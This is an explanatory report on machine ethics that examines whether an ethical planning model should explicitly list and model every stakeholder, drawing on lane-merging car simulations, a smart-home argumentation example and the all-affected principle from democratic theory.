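# Naming every stakeholder in a machine's ethical model: benefits and costs

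## How an ethical model can represent the people a machine affects

Machine ethics is the branch of AI research that tries to build moral considerations into how machines choose their actions. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) sorts the field's methods by the source of moral guidance: fixed rules, the consequences of actions, virtues, or collections of examples. With any of these methods, a designer has to decide how the machine's model will represent its stakeholders, or affected parties, meaning anyone whose welfare the machine's actions can change. The designer can list the stakeholders and model each one, or write general rules that protect them without listing them.

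Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021), computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, formalized this choice in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*. They argued that explicitly listing stakeholders makes the model more accurate, makes it less likely that a stakeholder is forgotten and reveals hidden assumptions, but requires more computation and more of the engineers' time. Their claims rest on a particular way of describing a machine's decisions, which is easiest to learn from their example.

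### A car at a lane closure

A road narrows from two lanes to one, say at roadworks. A self-driving car in the lane with the right of way can either make room for a car from the other lane (ALLOW) or drive on, merge, and keep the other car out (CONTINUE).

Planning researchers describe such a problem as a Markov decision process, whose parts include states, actions and a transition function. A state is a complete description of the situation. Here it has five factors: whether the car is moving, which lane it is in, its place in the queue, and the number of cars still to merge in each of the two lanes. An action is something the car can do in a state. The transition function, T(s, a, s′), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. In the lane example, the probabilities favour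 one lane over the other, and moving lanes over stationary ones, so cars in one lane tend to get through sooner.

The reward is a number each car receives at every time step. It is −1 for each step before the car reaches the single lane, so the rewards add up to the car's waiting time with a minus sign. A policy is a rule for choosing the car's action in each state. The value function gives each state the total reward the car can expect from there onwards under its policy, with later rewards counting a little less than earlier ones. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, a state from which the car will certainly wait three more steps has the value −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71.

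Solving the problem means finding the policy with the highest value in every state. With γ for the discount factor, that highest value satisfies

V(s) = maxₐ Σ over s′ of T(s, a, s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

which says that the best a car can do from s is to take the action with the best mix of immediate reward and value of the state that follows. In the lane example the solution is blunt: the car always chooses CONTINUE. Letting someone in costs it time, and nobody else's time appears in its reward. It does not follow that ALLOW is always the decent thing to do, since the drivers queuing behind the car are waiting too.

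### Keeping the task apart from the ethics

One remedy would be to deduct points from the car's reward whenever it shuts someone out. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) argued against this because small changes to a reward can produce large and unexpected changes in behaviour. They added that a single reward covering both the journey and the ethics requires a weighting between the two, which the designer ends up setting unintentionally.

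Their alternative, the ethically compliant autonomous system, has three components. The decision-making model is the planning problem just described, with no ethics in it. The moral principle, written ρ, is a test that a policy either passes or fails. The ethical context is whatever information the test needs: a set of forbidden states for one principle, models of other people for another. The planner then solves

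maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

It finds the policy π that does the task best among those that pass the test. The car cannot violate the principle, however much faster the journey would be. The designer can also calculate what Svegliato and colleagues call the price of morality, which is the largest gap, over all states, between the value of the best policy overall and the value of the best policy that passes. If no policy passes, the system is unrealizable, and the designer has to reconsider the task or the ethical context.

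Some evidence suggests that the separation helps. Svegliato and colleagues asked seven planning and robotics experts to impose the same driving requirements both ways. Every policy built with a separate principle met the requirements and was optimal for the task, while most of those built by editing the reward failed at least one of these tests. Mean development time was 24 minutes with a separate principle and 45 minutes with an edited reward. The group was small, though, and its members wrote duties with penalties and did not have to model another person.

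Most of the principles discussed below include a tolerance, τ, which sets how far a policy may depart from the principle and still pass. When the principle is based on duties, each duty has a penalty for neglect, and a policy passes if its expected total penalty is at most τ. In one of the driving simulations, complying reduced the car's task value by about 16 per cent with a tolerance of 3 and about 8 per cent with a tolerance of 9.

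### Duties without a list, and sums that need one

*An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2020) describes an early demonstration of the approach, in which a robot crossing a library had two duties, Quiet Operation and Personal Space. The robot took a longer route to avoid being too loud or too close to a human, with a "price of morality" of 15.2 per cent. The people in the library plainly benefit, but the model doesn't represent their welfare. It only attaches penalties to certain states of the robot. The driving simulations treat pedestrians in much the same way, representing them in the car's model as a factor called pedestrian traffic, which is either light or heavy.

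In philosophy, a moral community is the set of beings whose welfare counts in a moral decision. Nashed and colleagues point out that every machine with an ethical component has one, even if no one wrote it down. A machine that follows duties has an implicit moral community, set indirectly by the duties its designer included and the conditions under which they apply. A duty to tell the truth limits the community to beings that can communicate. A duty to keep to one's lane protects the driver, the passengers and other motorists, but by itself it may not reflect what cyclists, pedestrians, construction workers or an ambulance crew need from the car. A designer who includes this duty has therefore made a decision about cyclists, perhaps without having thought about them.

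Utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare overall, requires the designer to list whose welfare is counted. A moral community is explicit when its members appear in the model, each with a model of their own. Nashed and colleagues consider implicit communities acceptable where designers clearly communicate the shortcomings and assumptions, and do not hold that explicit ones are always better.

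The choice of whom to represent also arises outside planning. Research on algorithmic fairness mostly deals with systems that predict something about a person, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, observe that most formal definitions in that field represent only the person the decision is about. A parole decision also greatly affects the prisoner's dependants, but these definitions rarely include them.

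Moor (2009), in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, also used the terms "implicit" and "explicit", but to describe how a machine comes to act well rather than how its model picks out the people who count. He called a machine an implicit ethical agent if its designers built ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, into its construction. His examples are a cash machine that must pay out the right amount and an aircraft device that warns the pilot when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information about a situation and works out what it should do. Nashed and colleagues class every ethically compliant system as an explicit ethical agent, so on their labelling the library robot is an explicit agent even though its moral community is implicit.

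Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) argue in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* that a machine which receives a table of utilities and calculates the best action is still only an implicit ethical agent, because it exercises no autonomy in its ethical reasoning. On their view, even a car with a full list of road users, each with a value function, might not qualify as an explicit ethical agent. This report doesn't need to settle that dispute, because one can check whether a model contains a list of stakeholders by looking at the model.

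### What goes into an explicit moral community

Nashed and colleagues define the moral community as a set I = {1, 2, …, N} of agents that have moral standing with respect to the machine's operation. A moral community model contains a pair (Sᵢ, Vᵢ) for each agent i that the designer has chosen to model. Sᵢ is the set of states the agent can be in, and Vᵢ is a value function that assigns each state a number for how good it is for that agent. A cyclist's states might include riding in the lane, waiting at the kerb and lying in the road.

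A system need not model every member of the moral community, so there are three classes of system. An exclusive system, such as the library robot, has no moral community model. An inclusive system models every member, and a selective system models some members but not others. A car that models each nearby motorist but protects cyclists only by a minimum passing distance would be selective, provided its designer counted cyclists as members of the community.

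An ethical model is "inclusive" if it represents every member of the community its designer specifies, but that community may itself be incomplete. Nashed and colleagues note that the community at a lane closure could reasonably include cyclists, pedestrians, construction workers, emergency vehicles and even businesses that depend on the road. For simplicity, they include only other motorists and model all of them. The result is inclusive under their definitions, even though it represents no cyclists.

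The taxonomy also sorts systems by what they represent about each member. A state-aware system represents the situations a member might be in. A value-aware system represents how good those situations are for the member, and a transition-aware system represents how the machine's actions might move the member from one situation to another. Value-aware and transition-aware systems must also be state-aware, since a value or a change has to apply to some state.

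A transition-aware model also needs two functions for each member. The correspondence function pᵢ(s, sᵢ) gives the probability that member i is in state sᵢ when the machine is in state s. For example, if the car is at the front of the left lane, no other car can be there, so the probability of another car being in that state is zero. The impact function fᵢ(s, s′, sᵢ, sᵢ′) gives the probability that the machine's move from s to s′ causes member i to move from sᵢ to sᵢ′. For example, when the car merges, the car behind it moves up one place.

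These functions link the machine to each member separately, so they don't describe what two members do to each other, such as a motorist swerving towards a cyclist to avoid the machine. Capturing that requires joint planning, which considers all combinations of everybody's states. Nashed and colleagues regard joint planning as the most accurate option but think it usually takes far too much computation.

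### Three moral tests

With these ingredients a designer can write moral principles that refer to the people on the list. The 2021 paper offers three. Act utilitarianism and the Golden Rule both depend on how well off each member can expect to be after the machine acts, and the Golden Rule also compares that with how well off the member is now. The present expected value averages over the states the member might be in:

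Nowᵢ(s) = Σ over sᵢ of pᵢ(s, sᵢ) · Vᵢ(sᵢ)

The value to expect after action a also averages over what the action might lead to, first for the machine and then for the member:

Nextᵢ(s, a) = Σ over sᵢ of pᵢ(s, sᵢ) · Σ over s′ of T(s, a, s′) · Σ over sᵢ′ of fᵢ(s, s′, sᵢ, sᵢ′) · Vᵢ(sᵢ′)

**Act utilitarianism** requires that in every state the chosen action should produce a total welfare within τ of the best total available:

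for every s: Σᵢ Nextᵢ(s, π(s)) ≥ maxₐ Σᵢ Nextᵢ(s, a) − τ

**The Golden Rule**, in this version, requires that no action should leave any member worse off by more than τ:

for every s and every i: Nowᵢ(s) − Nextᵢ(s, π(s)) ≤ τ

Some invented numbers show how the two can disagree. Suppose the self-driving car affects only two other drivers, one waiting in the closing lane and one queuing behind the car.

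| Expected value for | Now | After ALLOW | After CONTINUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver in the closing lane | −8 | −3 | −9 |
| Driver behind the car | −6 | −9 | −5 |
| Sum | −14 | −12 | −14 |

At a tolerance of 1, the utilitarian test requires ALLOW because the total after CONTINUE is 2 below the best. The Golden Rule forbids ALLOW because the driver behind would lose 3, but it permits CONTINUE because the driver in the closing lane would lose only 1. At a tolerance of 0, the Golden Rule forbids both actions, so the system is unrealizable. At a tolerance of 3, both tests permit both actions, so the car follows its task and drives on.

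If designers leave the driver in the closing lane off the list, the utilitarian total becomes −9 for ALLOW and −5 for CONTINUE, so the same formula with the same tolerance of 1 gives the opposite action. The Golden Rule loses only the check that concerned the missing driver, and its other check is unchanged. This is why Nashed and colleagues recommend it for models that designers build piece by piece. Under either method, nothing in the calculation shows that someone is missing.

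**The veil of ignorance** comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed that people should choose rules as if they did not know their own place in society. In the planning version the designer picks some state factors to hide behind the veil, for example which lane a vehicle is in. Wherever the machine's state and a member's state agree on every factor outside the veil, their values must lie within τ of each other:

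for every i, s and sᵢ: if s and sᵢ agree on all unveiled factors, then |V(s) − Vᵢ(sᵢ)| ≤ τ

Here V is the value function of the machine's own policy. With the lane hidden, a car at the head of one queue should expect roughly the same wait as a car at the head of the other, given the same traffic. The test needs neither impact nor correspondence functions because it compares positions rather than predicting effects. However, each member's state factors must be a subset of the machine's own, so members must resemble the machine. This is easy when every member drives a car, but a pedestrian would be hard to include because their situation has little to do with lanes and queue positions. The utilitarian test and the Golden Rule can include members with quite different kinds of model.

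In the lane example, the utilitarian test also departs from the textbook theory by leaving the machine's own passengers out of the sum. The moral community consists of all *other* vehicles within a certain distance, and the passengers' interest in getting through is represented by the task that the planner maximises.

### Five claims and one experiment

Nashed and colleagues argue that a designer who builds an explicit moral community, modelling stakeholders one by one, can fit each model to its subject. The resulting constraints often approximate the real world better and allow more individual treatment. This assumes that stakeholders differ in ways that bear on the decision, and that the designer gets the differences right. Nashed and colleagues also argue that developers are less likely to overlook a person or a class of people when the ethical context requires them to represent everyone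 explicitly. Finally, they argue that listing and modelling every stakeholder can reveal assumptions the designer had taken for granted and that might otherwise cause unintended harm.

The paper covers the drawbacks as briefly as the benefits. Principles that refer to a list take a lot of computation to turn into constraints, and engineers have to model other agents as well as the machine. The paper supports the first point with formulas and timings.

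Its experiments simulate the lane closure. To compare behaviour, the researchers used a small version of the problem with queues of two, varied the tolerance, and recorded what the car did in several key states where it had a choice.

| Test | No policy passes | Always ALLOW | Depends on the state | Always CONTINUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | never | τ below 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | 3.80 and above |
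| Golden Rule | never | never | τ below 0.48 | 0.48 and above |
| Golden Rule, with an added accident risk | τ below 0.50 | never | never | 0.50 and above |
| Veil of ignorance, lane hidden | τ below 1.69 | never | never | 1.69 and above |

The tests lead to different driving, but their thresholds are not directly comparable, because the utilitarian tolerance applies to a total over all members and the Golden Rule's applies to each member alone. In the row with the accident risk, the planner returned no policy at low Golden Rule tolerances, because in at least one state every action put another driver at too much risk. Nashed and colleagues count this as a merit of the Golden Rule because it gives engineers a reason to stop and ask whether an autonomous system is the right solution. The utilitarian test always returns a policy, since one of the available totals is always the highest, even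 when all of them are bad.

The experiments do not test the comparison on which the three benefits depend. Every vehicle in the simulation has an identical model, so the simulation cannot show whether fitting a model to an individual improves accuracy. The paper also assumes that the other drivers share the car's goal, and it suggests taking their value function from the car's own plan for getting through without any ethics. It does test what happens when the impact and correspondence functions carry no information, which bears on accuracy in a narrower sense. The experiments also do not compare the car with one that has well-chosen duties but no list of stakeholders. The claims about forgetting and hidden assumptions concern how designers work, and the only designers involved wrote the paper and had settled on motorists before the simulation began.

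## Who belongs on the list, and what "every stakeholder" can mean

Nashed and colleagues listed only motorists to keep their example simple. A designer who wants to list everyone must first decide who counts as a stakeholder. Researchers use the word for either an affected party or a norm source, which is a party whose rules or values the machine uses, whether or not the action affects that party. Many parties are both, but a machine can use every norm source and still not account for the person it harms.

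### A smart home and its norm sources

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, proposed a design for a machine that takes moral advice from several parties at once. Each party has a software "avatar" that holds its norms, and the avatars form a council, named after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. The running example is a family home with cameras and air-quality monitoring. The home detects marijuana in a teenager's room, in a place where possession is illegal. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The family, the manufacturer and the law supply the norms, which combine with observations and background beliefs to give five arguments:

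- **A**, from the parents: don't alert the police. Smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, parents should learn of bad behaviour, and once they have, the police should not. The values behind this are health, responsibility and autonomy.
- **B**, from the law: alert the police, because a minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law and the police should learn of illegal behaviour. The values are health and legality.
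- **C**, from the manufacturer: don't alert the police, because the company should do good to its customers and not report them unless the law requires it. The values are good to consumers and privacy.
- **D**, from the teenager: if the smoking has a medical purpose, nobody can infer that it is illegal.
- **E**, from background knowledge: the smoking is recreational, because an observation rules out a medical purpose.

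Formal argumentation, a branch of logic for conflicting claims, treats these arguments as a graph of attacks. A and B attack each other because their conclusions conflict, and so do B and C. D attacks B by denying that the law applies, and E attacks D by denying its assumption. A set of arguments is admissible if its members don't attack each other and the set attacks every argument that attacks one of them. A preferred extension is an admissible set that isn't part of any larger admissible set. Nothing attacks E, so E belongs to every preferred extension and D belongs to none. The two preferred extensions are {B, E}, in which the home alerts the police, and {A, C, E}, in which it doesn't.

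To choose between them, Liao and colleagues ranked the values from highest to lowest: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and health. The set {B, E} rests on legality and health, while {A, C, E} rests on health and the other four. Under the "democratic" principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it has a value that ranks at least as high. {B, E} wins because it has legality, the highest value, so the home alerts the police. Under the "elitist" principle, a set is at least as good as another if all its values rank at least as high as some single value in the other. Both sets meet this condition because both include health, the lowest value, so they tie.

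Two of the three norm sources opposed a call to the police, but the ranking overrode them. If autonomy ranked first instead, the democratic principle would select {A, C, E}. Liao and colleagues took the ranking as given. They expected certification authorities to supply it, and thought the user could be free to set it in a non-critical system. In a family home, that user is probably a parent.

The teenager probably has the most to lose from a call to the police. Argument D could have prevented one. Without the observation behind E, nothing would attack D, so D would defeat B and no ranking would lead to a call. But D only concerns whether the law applies. Arguments about facts carry no values in this system, so the harm a police record would do to the teenager never enters the comparison. A friend visiting that evening would have no argument in the system.

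| Party | Supplies norms? | Can the decision change its welfare? |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | Yes | Yes |
| Manufacturer | Yes | Yes, through sales and liability |
| The law | Yes | No |
| Teenager | One claim, about whether the law applies | Yes |
| Visiting friend | No | Yes |

In *The Jiminy Advisor*, a longer version of the work, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) connect the two senses by holding that people and institutions affected by a machine's behaviour, including people who merely share an environment with it, should have the chance to tell it their moral preferences. That is a good reason to consult affected parties, but infants, dogs and passers-by who have never heard of the system can't supply norms. "Stakeholder" is still used to mean a source of norms. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, builds on Jiminy and gives the user, law enforcement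 and the manufacturer as examples of its stakeholders. The moral community of Nashed and colleagues, by contrast, is a list of affected parties, and a being can be on it without expressing a view.

### Inclusive by whose list?

Under Nashed and colleagues' definition, a car that models every motorist and no cyclists is inclusive if its designer listed only motorists as stakeholders. If a second designer also lists cyclists but has no time to model them, that car gets the less flattering label "selective", even though it behaves identically on the road.

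The definition could also be read more strictly. It describes the community as the agents who have moral considerability with respect to the system's operation, and who those agents are could be a fact about the world rather than the designer's choice. On that reading, the motorists-only car is not inclusive, and perhaps no car ever will be. But Nashed and colleagues let the developer decide which entities to model, and they treat their own list of motorists as the moral community. A regulator who hears that a system is inclusive therefore learns little without seeing the list.

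The phrase "every stakeholder" also leaves open whether the list contains individuals or classes. A designer can't name each cyclist a car will meet, but can list cyclists as a class and rely on the car's sensors to detect them. Even the lane simulation selects its stakeholders by a rule, which includes all other vehicles within a certain distance. A list can be complete at one level but not the other. A car designed with cyclists in mind may fail to detect one at dusk, and a car that tracks every moving object may have no model of what a cyclist needs.

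Modeling classes of stakeholders takes less work than modeling individuals, but it can hide conflicts. The smart home groups the parents and the teenager as "the family", yet the parents' norms require the home to tell them about the smoking, which the teenager may not want. One person can also belong to several classes. In 2023 Liao and colleagues noted that people, as pedestrians, would prefer that a car hit a wall and kill its one passenger rather than kill several pedestrians, but would surely prefer not to buy a car that does this. Separate models of pedestrians and passengers may therefore assign opposing values to the same people.

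### What qualifies a being for the list

Philosophers use the term moral considerability for whatever earns a being a place in the moral community. The usual starting point is *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978), in which Kenneth Goodpaster asked what condition a being must meet for moral agents to owe it consideration. He argued that being alive is enough, and that neither rationality nor sentience (the capacity to feel) is necessary. He also distinguished considerability from significance, so a tree may count morally without counting as much as a person.

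Nashed and colleagues list the main views on who counts as a stakeholder. Many forms of utilitarianism include all humans and many animals because they are sentient or conscious. Other theories include only those represented when a social contract is negotiated, or only those capable of logical reasoning. There are also serious arguments for including inanimate things.

The choice of criterion matters even at a lane closure. An adult cyclist qualifies under every criterion. A baby in the back of a car is alive and sentient but can't yet reason, and is part of a social contract only if someone negotiates for it. A deer at the roadside is sentient but can't reason or negotiate, and a tree is alive but meets none of the other criteria.

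Goodpaster's distinction has a counterpart in the planning model. Membership of the set I determines who counts, and the scales of the value functions determine how much each member counts in a utilitarian total. Nashed and colleagues suggest that designers can normalize the value functions where their scales are not comparable. If a designer rescales each one to run from 0 to 1, a driver whose worst outcome is two minutes' delay has the same range as a cyclist whose worst outcome is death. That is a strong moral judgement, although it looks like a technical adjustment. Under the Golden Rule, which forbids any action that harms a member by more than the tolerance, every member in effect has a veto, so a designer who adds the tree may find that no policy passes.

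### Why the list depends on the decision

After settling on a criterion, the designer still has to work out which of the qualifying beings a particular decision affects. Political theorists know a version of this question from disputes about who should vote. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, describes the boundary problem as the question of who is eligible to take part in which decisions. A popular answer is the all-affected principle. Its basic idea, as Fung and Gray (2024) explain in *The All-Affected Principle*, is that if a collective decision affects you, you should be able to influence it.

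Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, found a difficulty in this answer, which Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, sets out. Applied to a list of stakeholders, the argument runs:

1. The list should contain everyone the decision affects.
2. A decision affects people only if it changes their situation.
3. Whose situation changes depends on which option the decision-maker chooses.
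4. The decision-maker needs the list in order to choose.

So nobody can complete the list in time. In Lagerspetz's illustration, there are two options, and each would change the situation of a different person (call them Ann and Ben). If only actual changes count, only the person whose option is picked belongs on the list, yet the choice matters to both. The natural fix is to drop the second premise and list everyone whom any option could affect.

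But the options are also chosen. Someone who framed the question differently would have offered other options, which would affect other people. A dollar or an hour spent on one thing could also have gone to something else. Goodin concluded from this that the principle would in theory give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

A planning machine is better placed than an electorate, because its model fixes the available actions in advance. With the expected value Nextᵢ(s, a) defined earlier, a designer could say that party i belongs on the list if, in some state, two available actions leave i with different expectations:

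for some s, a and a′: Nextᵢ(s, a) ≠ Nextᵢ(s, a′)

This test includes both Ann and Ben, as well as people whom the machine harms by failing to help them. But who belongs on the list depends on the set of actions. A cyclist on a path beside the road may be equally well off whether the car chooses ALLOW or CONTINUE. If the designer adds a third action, pulling onto the path, the cyclist belongs on the list. The test can remove candidates from the list, but it can't find ones the designer has overlooked, because it requires a value of Nextᵢ, and so at least a rough model, for each candidate.

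The problem also involves a regress. Lagerspetz points out that a vote can't settle who the voters are, because someone would first have to decide who may vote in it. Nashed and colleagues recommend that developers rely on members of the affected communities to identify the stakeholders. The advice is sensible, but to follow it, developers need some idea of which communities to ask.

### What the replies cost

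Lagerspetz objects that if the list includes everyone possibly affected, the principle can no longer draw boundaries, which is what people wanted it for. Goodin's fallback is to approximate the ideal as closely as is feasible. Lagerspetz replies that this requires a measure of closeness. If it is impractical for the whole world to decide something, it doesn't follow that a state is the next best body and a town the third best. He grants that utilitarianism escapes this objection because utility is the measure. A designer who uses the utilitarian test could likewise ask how much expected welfare would be lost with a shorter list, whereas a set of duties provides no such common measure.

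Goodin also argued that it does no harm to include too many people. Suppose a decision affects a thousand people and a million others vote too. If people vote only on their interests, the million will split roughly evenly and cancel out. Lagerspetz answers that real voters act on trivial or mistaken interests, on prejudice, and on preferences about how other people live. Goodin's argument works better for machines. If a machine correctly models a party as equally well off under every action, that party adds the same amount to every utilitarian total and doesn't affect the decision. But small errors in the models can add up. In the invented figures for the lane closure, ALLOW beat CONTINUE by 2 points. If a designer added a million unaffected people, and each one's model wrongly favoured CONTINUE by 0.00001 points, the errors would total 10 points and reverse the decision.

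Another reply is to list only people whom the decision is likely to affect significantly, as in the amended version of the principle that Lagerspetz examines. That shortens the list, but someone has to set the threshold, and the threshold may exclude many people who each face a small risk. Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* describes a version in which each person's influence is proportional to their stake. A utilitarian total already works this way if the value functions share a scale, but it weighs only people on the list.

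Another principle is that everyone subject to an authority should have a say, whether or not a given decision affects them. Lagerspetz cites Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that since women had the right to mount the scaffold, they should also have the right to enter the legislature. A list based on this principle is easier to draw up in advance. For the smart home, it might include the residents and anyone bound by the contract with the manufacturer, but it would omit the neighbours. The principle gives little guidance for a car, which has no authority over the people it passes.

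The analogy with voting doesn't extend to future generations. Lagerspetz sets them aside because they can't take part in politics, and he doesn't count someone else speaking for them as participation. A list of affected parties can still include them, since nobody on it has to participate. The designer writes the value function for a cyclist and could write one for a person not yet born.

### Shops, animals, future people and small risks

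Nashed and colleagues mention businesses that depend on a working road. The stakeholders in a shop would be its owner and staff, since the shop itself feels nothing. One car's merge makes no measurable difference to their income, but a year of merges by a large fleet might, if it changed how well traffic flowed. The lane model covers a single merge and has no factor for trade. The shopkeeper's status as a stakeholder therefore depends on whether the decision is one merge or a policy for thousands of cars.

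Whether animals belong on the list depends on the designer's criterion. A deer can clearly be hurt, so a designer who includes all sentient beings has to list it, while one who includes only parties to a contract does not. A designer who never considers the question also leaves the deer out, but without a contract theorist's reasons for doing so.

Another example from Nashed and colleagues is an automated meal planner that optimizes only nutrition. It ignores, among other things, the dependants the user also feeds, the suppliers' labour practices and the carbon footprint of the ingredients. Carbon emissions affect people who don't exist yet. Nobody can list these people individually, because it isn't settled who they will be, so a model can include them only as a class, with an estimated size and an estimated value function. A single meal makes a minute difference to each of them.

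Some harms are only statistical. Suppose a car merges in a way that gives each cyclist it passes a one-in-a-million chance of an injury valued at −1,000. The expected loss per encounter is 0.001, so the merge passes the Golden Rule test at any tolerance of 0.001 or more. Over ten million encounters, about ten cyclists will be injured. Listing cyclists and modeling them perfectly would not change this result, because the test examines one decision and one person at a time. A utilitarian total would include the 0.001 loss, but it would still fall within a tolerance of ordinary size.

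### Stakeholders who appear after deployment

Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, doubt that anyone can know the full list of stakeholders before AI systems are fully deployed. They were writing about stakeholders as sources of norms, and named designers, users and regulators as the most evident groups. Their position paper, which grew out of a week of discussions between philosophers and engineers, argues for this doubt but gives no record of stakeholders whom designers discovered late. The doubt is stronger for affected parties. Regulators publish their rules and users buy the product, but people harmed by a machine may not know that a machine was involved.

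Deployment can also affect people in new ways. Charisi and colleagues imagine children who learn that driverless cars slow down for them and make a game of it. This delays passengers and might lead someone to disable the safeguards, which would endanger other pedestrians. A designer might have listed children as people to avoid hitting without foreseeing any of this. Charisi and colleagues also call society as a whole an easily overlooked stakeholder, because driverless cars and trucks may disrupt jobs and transport policy. A truck driver's lost job results from the decision to deploy the vehicles, not from any action in a vehicle's planning model, so even a complete list for the lane closure would omit that driver.

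Designers can revise a list of stakeholders. In the 2023 version of Jiminy, they can amend a party's norms offline when a new kind of sensitive situation arises, and they could add an affected party they had left out in the same way. But someone has to report the omission first, which is easier for a regulator or a paying customer than for a passer-by.

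## Does modelling people separately make the model more accurate?

The greater accuracy that Nashed and colleagues expect from individually fitted models depends on three premises:

1. The people on the list differ in ways that matter to the decision.
2. The designer can estimate those differences.
3. The moral principle responds to them, so a better model can change which actions pass.

If any of these fails, separate models add work without improving accuracy. "Accuracy" can also refer to either a model's predictions or its verdicts, and better predictions don't always produce better verdicts. Predictions are accurate if they match what each action would do to each person. Verdicts are accurate if the model permits the same actions it would permit with perfect predictions.

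### Three motorists and a cyclist

Suppose a merging car has two possible actions, and each affects three motorists and a cyclist. The invented figures below show how much each action would change each person's welfare, assuming that one point is the same amount of welfare for everyone.

| Change in welfare | CONTINUE | ALLOW |
|---|---|---|
| First motorist | +3 | +0.5 |
| Second motorist | +3 | +0.5 |
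| Third motorist | +3 | +0.5 |
| Cyclist | −5 | +0.5 |
| Sum | +4 | +2 |

CONTINUE has the higher utilitarian total by 2 points, but it fails a Golden Rule test with a tolerance of 2 because the cyclist loses 5. ALLOW passes the test because everyone gains.

If the designer gives the cyclist a copy of the motorists' model, the total for CONTINUE rises to +12, which is 8 points too high. The calculation includes the cyclist but omits the harm to them. The Golden Rule test reverses its verdict and accepts CONTINUE, because all four parties appear to gain 3. The verdict under act utilitarianism stays the same, because CONTINUE has the higher total either way.

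If the cyclist loses 9 instead of 5, the true total for CONTINUE is 0 and ALLOW has the higher total, but the copied model still gives CONTINUE +12. The utilitarian verdict changes once the cyclist's loss exceeds 7, so an error in modelling the cyclist changes the result of this test only when it is larger than the margin between the two actions.

A utilitarian total can be calculated without separate models. With the original figures, CONTINUE changes welfare by an average of +1 across the four parties, and 4 × 1 gives the correct total of +4. A designer who knew only the average would get the right total without knowing that anyone had been hurt, so separate models are useful to a utilitarian designer only for getting the average right. The Golden Rule test depends on the largest individual loss, which an average conceals. A designer who applied it to the average road user would find a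 gain of 1 and accept CONTINUE.

### When counts are as good as names

The example also contains more detail than either test uses. The three motorists are identical, so "three motorists and one cyclist" would do as well as four names. In general, suppose that a principle ignores who people are and that everyone of a given type has the same expected value after each action. With nₖ for the number of people of type k, the utilitarian total is

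Σᵢ Nextᵢ(s, a) = Σ over types k of nₖ · Nextₖ(s, a)

Listing each type of stakeholder once, with a count of its members, then gives the same verdict in every state as listing every stakeholder. The Golden Rule doesn't need the count if members of a type also start from the same expected value, because if one motorist's loss is within the tolerance, the other motorists' losses are too.

Counting people by type works only if people of one type are in the same situation and have the same preferences. Drivers at the front and back of a queue can have identical value functions and still gain very different amounts from a merge, so a designer who used counts would need a separate type for each position in the queue.

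*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is an example of a system that works with counts. It contains 98 small simulated environments based on the trolley problem, the dilemma of whether to sacrifice some people to save others. The machine observes each group of characters as a position, a type (human, animal or robot), a quantity and a marker for harm. In one environment, a trolley will kill five people unless the machine diverts it towards three others or pushes one bystander into its path.

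The researchers define two norms for this case. The first is to minimize harm, which they measure as expected deaths divided by five. The second is to avoid personal harm, which a policy violates if a push injures someone. They give the higher-ranked norm 200 times the weight of the lower. When avoiding personal harm ranks higher, their formula gives diverting the trolley a score of about 0.997 out of 1 and pushing the bystander about 0.004. With the ranking reversed, pushing scores about 0.80 and diverting about 0.40. The verdict depends on the numbers of people, how the harm comes about and the ranking, so naming the eight people on the tracks would not change it. Names would matter if the machine had a particular duty to one of them, such as a promise to protect that person, but then the principle would no longer ignore identity.

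Grouping people can cause harm even when they are alike, if it limits what the machine can do. In *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed and colleagues describe a power plant that must either meet a neighbourhood's whole demand or cut it off. If the designer divides the area into fewer neighbourhoods, some people may lose power unnecessarily. Suppose four neighbourhoods each need 30 kilowatts and the plant can supply 100. A model with four entries allows the plant to cut off one neighbourhood and supply the other three. If the designer merges them into two entries of 60 kilowatts each, the plant can supply only one entry, so two of the original neighbourhoods lose power. The finer model helps because the plant can switch off each neighbourhood separately.

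### Names with nothing behind them

A list with separate entries also needs information about how the machine's actions affect each entry. Nashed and colleagues tested this with an ablation study, which disables part of a system to see what depends on it. They kept every vehicle on the list, with its states and value function, but replaced the correspondence functions, the impact functions or both with uninformative versions. An uninformative correspondence function spreads its probability evenly over all the states another vehicle might be in, and an uninformative impact function spreads it evenly over all the changes that the machine's move might cause.

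| Version of the model | Act utilitarianism | Golden Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | ALLOW at τ below 1.80, CONTINUE from 3.80, mixed in between | Mixed below 0.48, CONTINUE from 0.48 |
| Uninformative correspondence functions | Mixed below 23.43, CONTINUE from 23.43 | No policy below 60.00, CONTINUE from 60.00 |
| Uninformative impact functions | CONTINUE at every tolerance | CONTINUE at every tolerance |
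| Both uninformative | CONTINUE at every tolerance | CONTINUE at every tolerance |

The formula for Nextᵢ explains the results for the impact functions. If every outcome for member i is equally likely whatever the machine does, then

Nextᵢ(s, a) = the plain average of Vᵢ over all of i's states

and the action a has dropped out. Under act utilitarianism, the totals for ALLOW and CONTINUE are equal, so both actions pass. Under the Golden Rule, the two actions have the same expected loss for each member, so the test must accept both or reject both, and in the experiment it accepted both. The planner was then free to choose whatever suited its own journey, which was CONTINUE.

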